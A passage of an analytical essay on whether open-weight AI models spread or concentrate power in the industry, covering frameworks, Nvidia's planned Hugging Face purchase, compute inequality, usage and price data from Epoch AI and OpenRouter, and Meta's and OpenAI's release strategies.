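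Ownership matters in this layer too, because a shared supplier can become much less useful to other laboratories when a competitor buys a large stake in it. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which organised such work for most of the leading laboratories. Google and OpenAI then reportedly cut back their dealings with it.

An open-weight model gives other developers some of the benefit of this work without the data itself. They can use the model to write training examples or grade another model's answers, which replaces part of what they would have paid people to do. Open models also spread useful data over more companies, because users' requests go to whoever hosts the model, while a closed model's developer can learn from all its users' requests, depending on its privacy terms. The companies with the most popular apps still collect the most data.

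### Software frameworks

Developers seldom program chips directly. They use a framework, a library of ready-made routines for building, training and running models. The most popular is PyTorch. A 2024 Linux Foundation report put PyTorch's use in model training at 63%, but the foundation has hosted PyTorch since 2022, so it is not a neutral source. PyTorch is open source, so nobody can use its popularity to charge for it.

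PyTorch usually runs on top of CUDA, Nvidia's own system for programming its chips. CUDA is free to use, but it runs only on Nvidia's hardware. Kirkwood notes that the French competition authority has expressed concern about the AI industry's dependence on it. Much of the code that makes a model run fast is tied to CUDA, although the weights are not. Makers of rival chips have to write equivalent code and keep it up to date, and publishing more weights doesn't reduce that work.

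Open-source software can bring a competitor closer to Nvidia. Portfolio's *Megállapodott egy chipgyártó az Nvidiával, el is szállt az árfolyama* (2026) reports that Cerebras, a rival chipmaker, agreed to combine its systems with Nvidia's. Nvidia's machines process the customer's request and Cerebras' machines generate the answer, while Dynamo, an open-source program from Nvidia, coordinates the two. Cerebras gains access to data centres full of Nvidia equipment, but it now has to fit its products to software whose development Nvidia largely directs.

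### The way to the user

Most people use whichever assistant comes with their phone, search engine or office software. Google's Android runs roughly 70% of the world's smartphones and Apple's iOS runs nearly all the rest, a market as concentrated as one with about 1.7 equal-sized suppliers. Microsoft can quickly add an assistant to Word and Excel. These companies can benefit without owning the best model, because they can pay for one or download one.

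Open weights make it cheaper for a newcomer to offer a rival assistant, but they don't secure it a place on phone home screens. Distribution may be the layer of the industry that publishing models changes least. How many people use open models is a separate question, and depends on more than who controls the phones.

### Why a large company gives software away

Android is the clearest precedent for a company strengthening its position by opening its software. Google published the core of the system in 2008 for any phone maker to use for free. Google earned its money from search advertising. An operating system is a complement of a search engine, so cheap smartphones led to more searches.

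The licence for Android's core let phone makers change it. But buyers expected Google's app store, which was not open. The European Commission found in 2018 that manufacturers who wanted the store had to install Google's search app and browser and promise not to sell any phone with a version of Android that Google had not approved. The Commission concluded that this had kept several large manufacturers from selling devices with Amazon's version, and fined Google €4.34 billion. In 2022 the EU's General Court upheld most of the decision and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion.

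When American restrictions cut Huawei off from Google's services in 2019, the company could still use Android's open-source code. It kept selling phones in China, where people did not rely on Google's apps, but its sales in the rest of the world collapsed. The open code was enough for independence only where Huawei could supply the closed parts another way.

PyTorch benefited its owner by setting a standard. Facebook released the framework in 2017, when Google's TensorFlow was the leading one. In April 2023 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that PyTorch had become the industry standard, and that this made it easier to fit outside developers' work into Meta's systems. New employees also arrived knowing the company's tools. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with researchers, companies and public bodies, describes how whoever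 controls a framework like PyTorch shapes the whole field's default designs, working methods and benchmarks, and so influences what other people research.

This influence has limits. Meta handed PyTorch to a foundation in 2022, and several of its competitors sit on the foundation's board. Governments can also support alternatives. Smith and colleagues mention that France has funded the core developers of scikit-learn, another free machine-learning library, which has been downloaded more than 3.5 billion times.

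Widder and colleagues argue that large firms also benefit from the free labour of people who improve their open projects. Outsiders fix errors, adapt a model to other languages and find ways to run it on cheaper machines, and the company that published it can adopt whatever works. But competitors and the volunteers themselves can use the same improvements. The work therefore favours the large firm mainly when that firm also owns something scarce that the improved software makes more valuable, as Google did with its app store and Nvidia does with its chips.

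### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy the model-sharing site Hugging Face for $12.9303 billion. By the company's count, more than 18 million people share over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets there, and more than 200,000 companies use it. The announcement doesn't include a market share, which would be hard to interpret because anyone can put a copy of an open model on another site.

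A hub's power comes from habit and convenience. Hugging Face also maintains Transformers, a software library that lets people load very different models with nearly the same code. Developers will find it hard to win users quickly if their new model does not work with the library. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted a critic of the purchase who calls the library the gatekeeper for model releases. He thinks it has leaned towards Nvidia so far only because everyone uses Nvidia's chips, but he expects ownership to create a motive to disfavour Nvidia's competitors.

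An analyst at the research firm Forrester told SiliconANGLE that the purchase will also let Nvidia see which models and datasets are gaining users weeks before the wider industry does, and design its next chips accordingly. A rival chipmaker that tests its products through Hugging Face might reasonably wonder what Nvidia learns from those tests.

Nvidia has made four promises, which Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a small site that follows executives' commitments, has traced to their origins:

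- Hugging Face will stay an open platform for the whole AI industry.
- People can go on uploading and downloading the models and datasets they choose.
- The platform will continue to support chips from other companies.
- Nobody will have to use Nvidia's computing power to build on Hugging Face or to run models through it.

The first three are in Nvidia's filing with the American stock market regulator. The fourth is not, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made it on his own social media account and in the company's announcement. A false statement in a filing can have legal consequences, but describing a plan in a filing does not bind the company to it forever.

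A more serious weakness is that Nvidia could keep all four promises and still favour itself. The Indian Express reports that some commenters worry models on the site might run fastest on Nvidia's chips. Support for a rival chip could also arrive a few weeks late, or the site could suggest Nvidia's hardware by default, without breaking any of the promises. Inside the Suits proposes a better test, which is whether, a year after the deal closes, people can still upload, download and run a model made for AMD's or Intel's chips on equal terms.

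Nvidia has a reason to behave well. An investor quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) points out that neutrality keeps developers on the platform. Anyone may copy the model files, so an obvious abuse would drive people to other sites. A slight, steady preference for Nvidia's hardware would be harder to notice and probably wouldn't annoy 18 million people enough to make them move.

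The US Department of Justice is looking into the purchase. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, an October 2026 Reuters report that relies on two unnamed people, says officials have asked whether it would let Nvidia capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI", how Nvidia could use the site to harm rivals, and who competes with Hugging Face. The department was already investigating Nvidia's general conduct, in an investigation that began under President Biden. In that investigation, officials have examined Nvidia's earlier purchases of Run:ai, whose software helps AI chips run more efficiently, and SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. They have also explored whether Nvidia offered larger allocations of scarce chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment. The inquiry into the Hugging Face purchase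 is not evidence of wrongdoing and may lead to nothing.

On 4 December 2026 the deal had not closed. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), the companies still aimed to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators agreed. About $11.9 billion of the price would go to Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion to a scheme to retain its employees. Huang, who had personally made the fourth promise, left Nvidia in November and held no position there for a few weeks before returning as chief executive on 1 December. His absence is a good argument for having regulators write such promises into the conditions of a merger.

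Even formal conditions can fail. When Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, China attached seven conditions to its approval. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Huang confirms Nvidia's 'nonpublic' deal with China* reports that Chinese authorities preliminarily found in September 2025 that Nvidia had violated them. Nvidia replied that the findings concerned its compliance with American export controls. If so, American rules prevented Nvidia from keeping its promise to China, and something similar could happen to a platform that promises to carry models from every country.

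If the purchase goes through, one company will hold the leading position in AI chips and own both the programming system most developers use with them and the main site for open models. Nvidia says it is already the largest contributor to that site, with more than 500 models of its own. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced a $6 billion deal in August 2026 with Poolside, a startup that makes AI for programmers, to support open AI in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* describes a December 2026 statement in which Huang repeated the July open letter's case against dependence on a handful of companies, but open models do much less to reduce dependence on a company that sells what every model needs.

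### The same weights, a thousand times the computing power

Two organisations with the same model are not equally powerful if one of them can run it far more. The number of copies that an organisation can run at once is

N = C / c,

where C is its computing power and c is what one copy needs. With a thousand times as much computing power, it can run a thousand times as many copies. If one copy does the work of one programmer, a small firm has gained a programmer and a large one has gained a thousand.

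The value of the extra copies depends on the task. Suppose many copies try to solve the same problem, each succeeds with probability p, and someone can easily check which answer is right. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 63% |
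| 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | Almost 100% |

Extra computing power makes the most difference to tasks that the model can just barely do. The small organisation does nearly as well as the large one on an easy task, but if only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the small one will almost certainly fail and the large one will probably succeed. Searching for weaknesses in software is such a task because a quick test shows whether an attack works, but legal advice is not, because there is no quick test for a good legal argument. The formula somewhat overstates the large organisation's chance of success, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not independent.

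An organisation can also use its computing power to let each copy reason for longer, though the returns seem to diminish. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it published charts in which accuracy on mathematics problems rose roughly with the logarithm of the computing power used per answer. On such a curve, each tenfold increase in computing power improves accuracy by about the same amount, so a thousandfold advantage yields three such improvements. An organisation with that advantage can still do a thousand times as much work by running more copies.

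A town council and a property company might prepare for a planning dispute with the same free model. Both can write a competent brief. But the company can also have the model read every document the council has published in thirty years, draft objections to each argument the council is likely to make, and test them on a hundred simulated judges. The council is better off than it would be without the model, but it may still lose to an opponent that can afford to use the model more.

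Renting machines helps a small organisation with short bursts of work. A thousand machines for one hour cost about the same as one machine for a thousand hours, so the organisation can briefly act like a large one if a cloud company has machines to spare and agrees to serve it. Over a whole year, its budget still limits how much work it can do. The same inequality exists with closed models, since rich customers can buy more answers. Open weights reduce it a little when competition between hosts lowers the price of each answer, but they also let a large cloud company run a small laboratory's model on a scale the laboratory could never afford.

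### Openings for followers

Openness may also help firms that are not already strong. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) studies AI as a global value chain, a method developed for industries in which a few lead firms organise the work of many others around the world. Researchers use it to ask who controls each stage, who keeps the profit, and how a supplier in a poorer country can learn enough from the lead firm to move on to better-paid work. Foster treats the publication of a model as this kind of relationship between the developer and the firms that build on it.

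Foster calls the developers' motive "strategic market openness". A company that publishes a model hands part of the production to others, much as a clothing brand leaves the sewing to contractors, and hopes to advance in the competition for world leadership in AI. It can then control the firms that build on the model in several ways, depending on how they use it. Foster is critical of the leading companies' power, but he argues that their rivalry spreads valuable technology to firms that could not have developed it, and that some of these firms may use what they learn to catch up.

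A model can bring economic benefits without meeting a strict definition of open source. Foster points out that even partly open resources can cut costs, build skills and transfer technology. A firm in Nairobi that learns to fine-tune and run an open-weight model gains experience it can use with the next one, even if the developer never published the training data. Critics who call such releases openwashing may be right that the term "open" is misleading but still underestimate the economic effect.

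The rise of Chinese developers fits Foster's account but doesn't prove it, because many of them also had a large home market, skilled researchers and wealthy investors. A follower without any of these advantages may learn to use models very well but never train a competitive one.

Another reply is that an open alternative can restrain a dominant company without displacing it. Smith and colleagues write that open source has historically helped to challenge incumbents and made alternatives viable in otherwise concentrated markets. The usual example is Linux, a free operating system that runs most of the world's servers. No company can charge a high price for a server operating system while a good free one exists. But after Linux prevented a monopoly in server operating systems, cloud computing, which runs on top of them, became highly concentrated. Amazon and Google, which are among the largest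 users of Linux, built their cloud businesses on it.

Something similar seems likely in AI. Open models limit what companies can charge for closed ones, but not what Nvidia or TSMC can charge, because the alternative to an expensive chip is another chip, which someone has to manufacture. Even model prices stay limited only if someone keeps publishing good models. If Foster is right that companies publish models to gain ground in a race, those that fall behind have the strongest reason to do it, and a company that has won has very little reason to continue.

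## Have open models spread power so far?

Open models can hold down the prices and influence of closed developers only if the models are nearly as good as closed ones and people are willing to use them. Researchers have tried to measure both, and to track who makes the open models. Most of their data covers a small part of the market. Several of the best-known figures come from one company, OpenRouter, which lets customers use hundreds of models from many hosts through a single API.

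### How far the best open models trail

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Epoch measures this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, and its GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

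Epoch AI computed the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the open-weight model with the highest score up to that day and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag is the time between that date and the day in question, and four months is the average over all the days. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI resampled the test results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

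That test is generous, since an open model can pass it while probably being somewhat worse. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grows to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, scored 151.6, which is above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which came out in November 2025. By raw score, Kimi K2.6 was therefore about five months behind at release, and the lag grew until someone published a better open model.

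Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average lag of three months, or about 7 points, from January 2023 to October 2025. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because one figure averages almost three years and the other only five months. But it counts against the idea that the gap keeps shrinking. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that open models needed 27 weeks to match the best closed model on a test of PhD-level science questions in the first half of 2024, and only 13 weeks a year later. They described the catch-up as accelerating, but the acceleration does not seem to have lasted.

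Epoch AI gives two reasons why its 2026 estimate of the lag may be too low. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see in advance, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. On private tests alone, the 2026 lag looks more like eight to ten months, compared with four to six on public tests. Second, developers of closed models do not always release their best models, and the index can include only models with enough public results.

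By late October 2026, Epoch AI had not updated the general estimate. Two newer entries in *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work, give longer lags for particular skills: about seven months for understanding furniture assembly from photographs, and six to seven for cyberattacks. But *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that, on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. The best closed model at the time scored 60 on that index, while GLM-5.2 scored 51, so an open model can be only a few months behind and still much less capable when closed models are improving quickly.

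Mozilla claimed a much smaller gap in its first *State of Open Source AI* report, published in July 2026, saying that the difference in performance had narrowed to 3%. Percentages like this are hard to interpret when models are close to the maximum score. If a closed model answers 97% of questions correctly and an open one 94%, the gap is 3 points, but the open model makes twice as many mistakes. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, notes that closed models still led on reasoning and on complex tasks that a model carries out largely by itself.

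For many customers, the lag may matter less than whether a model is good enough for their work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 became good enough in the summer of 2026. It claims that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025, but that the newer models can handle many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. If this is right, open models only recently became serious rivals in the most profitable part of the market, and figures from 2025 would not show it.

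### Who uses them, and where the money goes

People often cite Nagle and Yue for the claim that closed models have about 80% of use and 95% of revenue. Nagle and Yue collected daily data from OpenRouter from May to September 2025. On average, open models processed 20.67% of the tokens and brought in 4.18% of the revenue, which they estimated by multiplying tokens by listed prices. In one week of September, customers spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on those of DeepSeek, the leading open developer.

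The revenue figure adds less than it seems to. Open models cost about 16% as much per token as closed ones, so a 21% share of tokens had to produce a revenue share of about

(0.21 × 0.16) / (0.21 × 0.16 + 0.79) ≈ 4%.

Open models' low share of revenue partly reflects their low prices, which their advocates promised. It is worrying only for what it suggests about who can afford to train the next model.

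OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market that Nagle and Yue studied, and that market excludes chatbots sold by subscription, such as ChatGPT. The data also misses models that people run on their own machines, which makes open models look less popular than they are. But OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to try alternatives, which makes open models look more popular. Nagle and Yue think their sample favours open models on balance. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) considered using OpenRouter's data for *Economies of Open Intelligence* but decided against it, because they found its range of models and users limited and skewed towards models that lack an API elsewhere.

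Mozilla similarly reports that open models account for roughly a third of "real-world AI usage" but 4% of the revenue. Its report rests on the same kind of data, so it does little to confirm the finding independently. According to Carey, Mozilla analysed OpenRouter's records of 100 trillion tokens and added a survey of developers. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* also lists the Linux Foundation, where Nagle is advising chief economist, among the sources.

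Mozilla's two numbers are also hard to reconcile. If open models handled a third of the tokens but earned only 4% of the revenue, their price per token would be about a twelfth that of closed models, roughly half the relative price that Nagle and Yue measured. Mozilla may have combined a newer token count with an older revenue estimate. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same Mozilla report for a 20% share of tokens, not a third.

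All these figures are now out of date for OpenRouter itself. Open models gained share there until August 2025, then lost some of it. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models alone went from a small fraction of use in March 2026 to more than half by the summer. Open-weight models as a whole have since accounted for as much as 69% of tokens.

A token share can still exaggerate economic importance. In November 2025, about 80% of the tokens that DeepSeek's models processed on OpenRouter were for role-play and 5% were for programming, while programming made up 60% for Anthropic's models. A company that supplies entertainment has some cultural influence, but less power over an economy than one whose models write other companies' software. If Cloutier and colleagues are right about the newest models, this difference will have shrunk in 2026.

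Large businesses may behave differently from OpenRouter's customers. Advocates of open models, including an employee of a company that publishes them, repeat the claim that three providers hold 88% of enterprise API use. The number appears to come from a 2025 report by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, which gave Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. On the Herfindahl index, that is as concentrated as a market with about 3.5 equal suppliers. Menlo Ventures bases such estimates on surveys of business customers, and it is a major investor in Anthropic, the company it ranked highest. The figure also covers only purchases through an API, so it would exclude a bank that runs an open model on its own servers. It is reasonable evidence that businesses mostly buy closed models, but it doesn't show that three companies supply 88% of all the AI that businesses use.

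### Why customers stay with closed models

Many customers in Nagle and Yue's data seemed to be paying more for less capable models. Alibaba's open Qwen 235B model scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and programming and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Among models with similar prices and test scores, customers used the open ones 63% to 88% less than the closed ones. In some versions of the analysis, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

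They then calculated that spending would fall by about 70% if every customer of a closed model switched to an open one that was both cheaper and better on a given test. Across the whole market, that would save $24.8 billion a year. This figure depends on Menlo Ventures' estimate of the market's size and assumes that everyone else behaves like OpenRouter's customers.

*Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) suggests several reasons why customers do not switch to open models. They may have adapted their work to how a particular model behaves, trust a well-known supplier, or not have heard of the latest open models. Closed providers can also offer contractual guarantees, and some customers are wary of models from China.

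A simpler explanation for part of the puzzle is that the open models were not really better. Nagle and Yue relied on well-known tests, and Epoch AI's evidence suggests that open models do worse when their developers cannot prepare for the questions. A programmer who tries both models on her own code and keeps the expensive one may know something that the scores do not reflect. The $24.8 billion is therefore best read as the value customers place on everything that tests and prices leave out, which includes habit and probably quality.

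### Who makes the open models

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, analysed the platform's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025, which covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. For most comparisons they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because automatic software keeps fetching some old models that nobody uses.

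Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of open model downloads. Then Stable Diffusion, an open model that makes images, attracted thousands of hobbyists, who adapted it to particular artistic styles. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top twenty rose from 20% to more than 50%. Models made by companies accounted for 69% of downloads up to 2022 and 37% in 2025. Downloads became less concentrated across models, developers and countries.

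In 2025 it began to rise again. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%, putting China ahead for the first time. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team together had about 14% of downloads. The other large shares belonged to individuals without a known affiliation (33.8%) and to international or online groups (23.8%).

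These last two groups are less independent than they look, because much of their work is repackaging or adapting other people's models. For example, lmstudio-community, which converts models to run on personal computers, had 16.4% of recent downloads, more than any company. The ranking counts these downloads under whoever uploaded the files, so it understates how much people depend on the original developers. As in the earlier example of ten platforms built on three base models, a market can have many suppliers of finished models but few suppliers of the base models they are built on.

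Downloads are also a poor measure of use. A hosting company may download a model once and serve it to a million customers, and some downloaded models are never opened. A test program that fetches a fresh copy every night can add hundreds of downloads a year. Closed models have no downloads, so the counts can't show open models' share of the whole market. Most downloads also have little to do with frontier AI. The median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million weights, compared with about a trillion in Kimi K2, and only about a fifth of downloads were of models that generate text. Longpre and colleagues call downloads a proxy at best, though they think Hugging Face's counts are the most reliable data on open models.

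The Chinese lead is clearer among the most capable models. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, the strongest open-weight models come from Moonshot, Zhipu AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scores 140.8, almost 11 points below Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Meta, once the leading publisher of open models, offered Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a hosted service. Among all models, open and closed, the United States still leads. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average.

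The 2025 figures are mixed on whether power has spread or only moved from a few American companies to a few Chinese ones. Concentration rose in Hugging Face downloads but fell in open-model use on OpenRouter, where DeepSeek's share dropped from nearly 80% to about 40% as Qwen and other Chinese models grew. That raised the effective number of suppliers there from less than 1.6 to perhaps as many as six. But all the main gainers are subject to the same government, which could tell them to stop publishing their models.

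A customer in Brazil or Kenya is still better off with companies from two countries competing for their business than with companies from only one. The Chinese developers cannot take back models that people have downloaded, but they decide what to publish next. Alibaba already offers some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, only through an API.

### Do open releases lower prices?

There is good evidence that open models are cheap and that many companies compete to sell them. OpenRouter listed 16 hosts for DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5. Customers could buy Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 through five channels, but all five charged the same price. In the summer of 2025, open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models.

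Nagle and Yue credit competition between hosts for most of this difference. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was only −0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for about 5% of the variation in their prices (on a logarithmic scale). Small models are cheap to run and easy to host, which could produce the same pattern without much competition. The identical prices for Claude are more persuasive, since they show that extra sellers do not lower the price when the developer sets it.

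It is harder to tell whether open releases make closed models cheaper. Nagle and Yue think this is likely but did not test it, and prices within a family of models hardly changed during the five months they studied. Carey reports that the price of answers as good as GPT-4's fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens, and that Mozilla attributes much of the drop to open releases. Better chips, more efficient models and competition between closed developers must also have contributed. A better test would be whether closed developers cut prices only on the models that a new open release competes with.

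Nagle and Yue also estimated that if open models had disappeared in 2025, their users would have had to spend an extra $350 million to $1.23 billion a year on the cheapest closed models of equal quality, or between 1% and 3.5% of the whole market's spending. The saving is small, partly because closed developers sell cheap models too. But the estimate holds the prices of closed models fixed, so it leaves out any effect open models have in keeping those prices down, which could be the larger benefit.

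The savings have probably grown since then. Asplund estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% as customers moved to Chinese open models in 2026. OpenRouter earns a percentage of what its customers spend, so unless it changed its fee, customers were paying much less per token. They saved this money by switching models rather than through price cuts by closed developers.

### What bond prices suggest

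Investors might anticipate effects that can't yet be measured in the AI market. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied American bond yields around the releases of 23 open and 24 closed models from late 2022 to 2025. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets at its current price. Yields on long-term government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points in the 15 trading days before and after a typical closed release, and rose by about as much around a typical open one. Corporate bonds showed a similar pattern.

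In standard economic theory, long-term interest rates rise when people expect to be much richer in future, because they have less reason to save. Rates also rise when people think the world may end. This would mean that investors expected more growth from open models than from closed ones, or saw a greater chance of an extremely good or bad outcome. Björkegren mentions other possible explanations, such as a free model leading many companies to borrow money to build their own systems. The difference between open and closed releases did not seem to depend on how good the models were or whether they came from China.

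The result is interesting but fragile. Each release has a window of 31 trading days, so the windows for the 47 releases total 1,457 days in a period of roughly 700 trading days. An average day therefore falls in about two windows, and Björkegren has to assume that the effects of different releases simply add up. In some of his checks, the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend. Anything else that moved interest rates could also distort the comparison if it coincided more often with one kind of release.

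Even if the pattern is real, it is weak evidence about power, because faster growth could come with more concentration or less. The shares of the big American technology companies would be a better guide, because investors who expected open models to weaken those companies should sell their shares. Björkegren found some sign that the shares did worse around open releases, especially in 2023 and 2024, but the results were too noisy for him to draw a conclusion.

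### Entry, exit and diversity

Newcomers have clearly entered the business of hosting and adapting models. By November 2025 OpenRouter was connected to more than 60 hosts, many of which could not exist if developers kept all their weights private. The hobbyists and small groups on Hugging Face are also entrants, although we can't tell from download counts whether any of them earn a living. There is less evidence that openness has helped anyone become a developer of base models. Moonshot and Zhipu AI now develop them, but both had their own investors and computing power, and nobody has worked out how much they owe to other people's published models.

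Evidence that customers can leave became much stronger in 2026. If more than half of the use on a platform can shift to open models within about four months, its customers are not trapped. Anthropic, Google and xAI had already each led the closed developers on OpenRouter within a single year. But OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models, but only 51% had put one into a working product, compared with 63% for closed models. Larger companies were hardly more likely than small ones to have put an open model into a product, and the firm that ran the survey blames a lack of mature tools and support.

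When the American government's order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, customers had a strong reason to look for models they could keep. The Open Source Initiative, citing Mozilla, reports that use of the most popular open-weight models rose by more than 90% that month. The order may not explain all of the rise, because the move to Chinese open models had begun in March. Keeping a copy has also become more practical for people without a data centre. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year.

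The promise of diversity has the least evidence behind it. Shares of tokens, revenue and downloads don't measure whether people now have models with different values, or good models in more languages. Outsiders are also less able to check what data the models were trained on. In 2022, 79% of downloads on Hugging Face were of models whose developers had made the training data available, and by 2025 this had fallen to about 39%. The shared mistakes that Kim, Garg and colleagues found suggest that hundreds of thousands of models may still give much the same answers.

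## What, apart from danger, keeps developers from opening everything?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't charge much for them, because anyone with the file can copy it for almost nothing. It can still charge people to run the model on its servers, but it has to match the prices of hosts that didn't pay for the training, so it has little left over to recover what it spent.

Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* separates this investment from the cost of inference. Research costs the same regardless of the number of customers, but the total cost of inference grows with sales. If it costs 50 cents to generate the tokens that bring in $1, $100 million of revenue requires $50 million of inference. Other companies that use published weights avoid the cost of the research but still have to pay for inference. A developer that can run its own model more cheaply than anyone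 else could therefore earn something even from a model it has published, though its advantage would have to be large to pay for the training.

### Why companies publish anyway

Giving a model away makes business sense when

profit gained elsewhere > profit lost on selling access.

A developer can gain from releasing a model openly by selling complements, such as chips or advertising, or by hiring engineers who already know its tools. Open release can also help exports. A bank in Jakarta that would never send its records to a service in Beijing may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines.

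The revenue a company gives up by publishing a model depends on how good the model is. Suppose publishing would earn a company an extra $300 million a year in its other businesses. If the model is mediocre and would bring in only $50 million from paying customers, the company should publish it. If its next model is the best in the world and could earn $2 billion, the company should keep it closed, even though its opinion of openness hasn't changed. The commercial motive for publishing is therefore weakest for the models other people most want. This fits Foster's account of companies that publish to catch up.

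### Meta opens, closes and half reopens

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made his best-known case for open models in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. He wanted to ensure that no competitor could restrict a technology Meta depended on, as Apple had done with its rules for phone apps. He also expected AI to move so quickly that Meta would not lose a lasting advantage by giving away one model. Meta did not rely on selling models for its income, and Fortune (2025) quotes his claim that releasing Llama "doesn’t undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research".

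A year later Meta was spending heavily on a new lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He gave safety as the reason. But the TechCrunch article *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* points out that closed models also give a company more control over how it makes money from them.

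Meta released the laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without its weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes it as a clean break from Llama, which had a middling reception, and reports that Zuckerberg promised open models later. Muse Spark did not lead the field. *Life After Llama* reports that it did well on some health and image tests but fell short in programming and in tasks that a model does largely on its own. The inequality above would suggest publishing such a model. Meta may have kept it closed because it hoped to lead soon and was building a business selling access, which it did not have in 2024.

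Meta set low prices when that business began. *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that Meta, like Google, can subsidise its models with advertising revenue, while other laboratories depend on what their customers pay. Zuckerberg complained that these laboratories' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins". A company can shrink its competitors' margins with a cheap hosted model as well as with a free download.

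Meta returned to publishing weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a family of models that Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, describes as small enough to run on a laptop. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its size as 30 billion weights and its licence as Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use. Muse Glimmer learned by distillation from Meta's larger Muse model, which was closed.

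In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg promised to resume releasing "some" open models. He argued that a few institutions should not control superintelligence and that wide distribution would create a balance of power. But he also wrote that "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". A company that believes this has a good reason to withhold its best model for at least that long.

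Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta would also publish the weights of its more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Meta released them on 15 October, a little over nine weeks later. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model has 816 billion weights. The title compares it only with other US models, so Chinese open models may be better. The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free, which implies that others will have to pay or ask permission. Glimmer, a less valuable model, has no such condition.

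### What OpenAI gives away

OpenAI made a similar choice a year earlier. In August 2025 it published gpt-oss in two sizes, its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2 in 2019. Two days later it launched GPT-5 as a hosted service only. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told Reddit users that January, soon after DeepSeek released R1, that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that the issue was not the company's highest priority.

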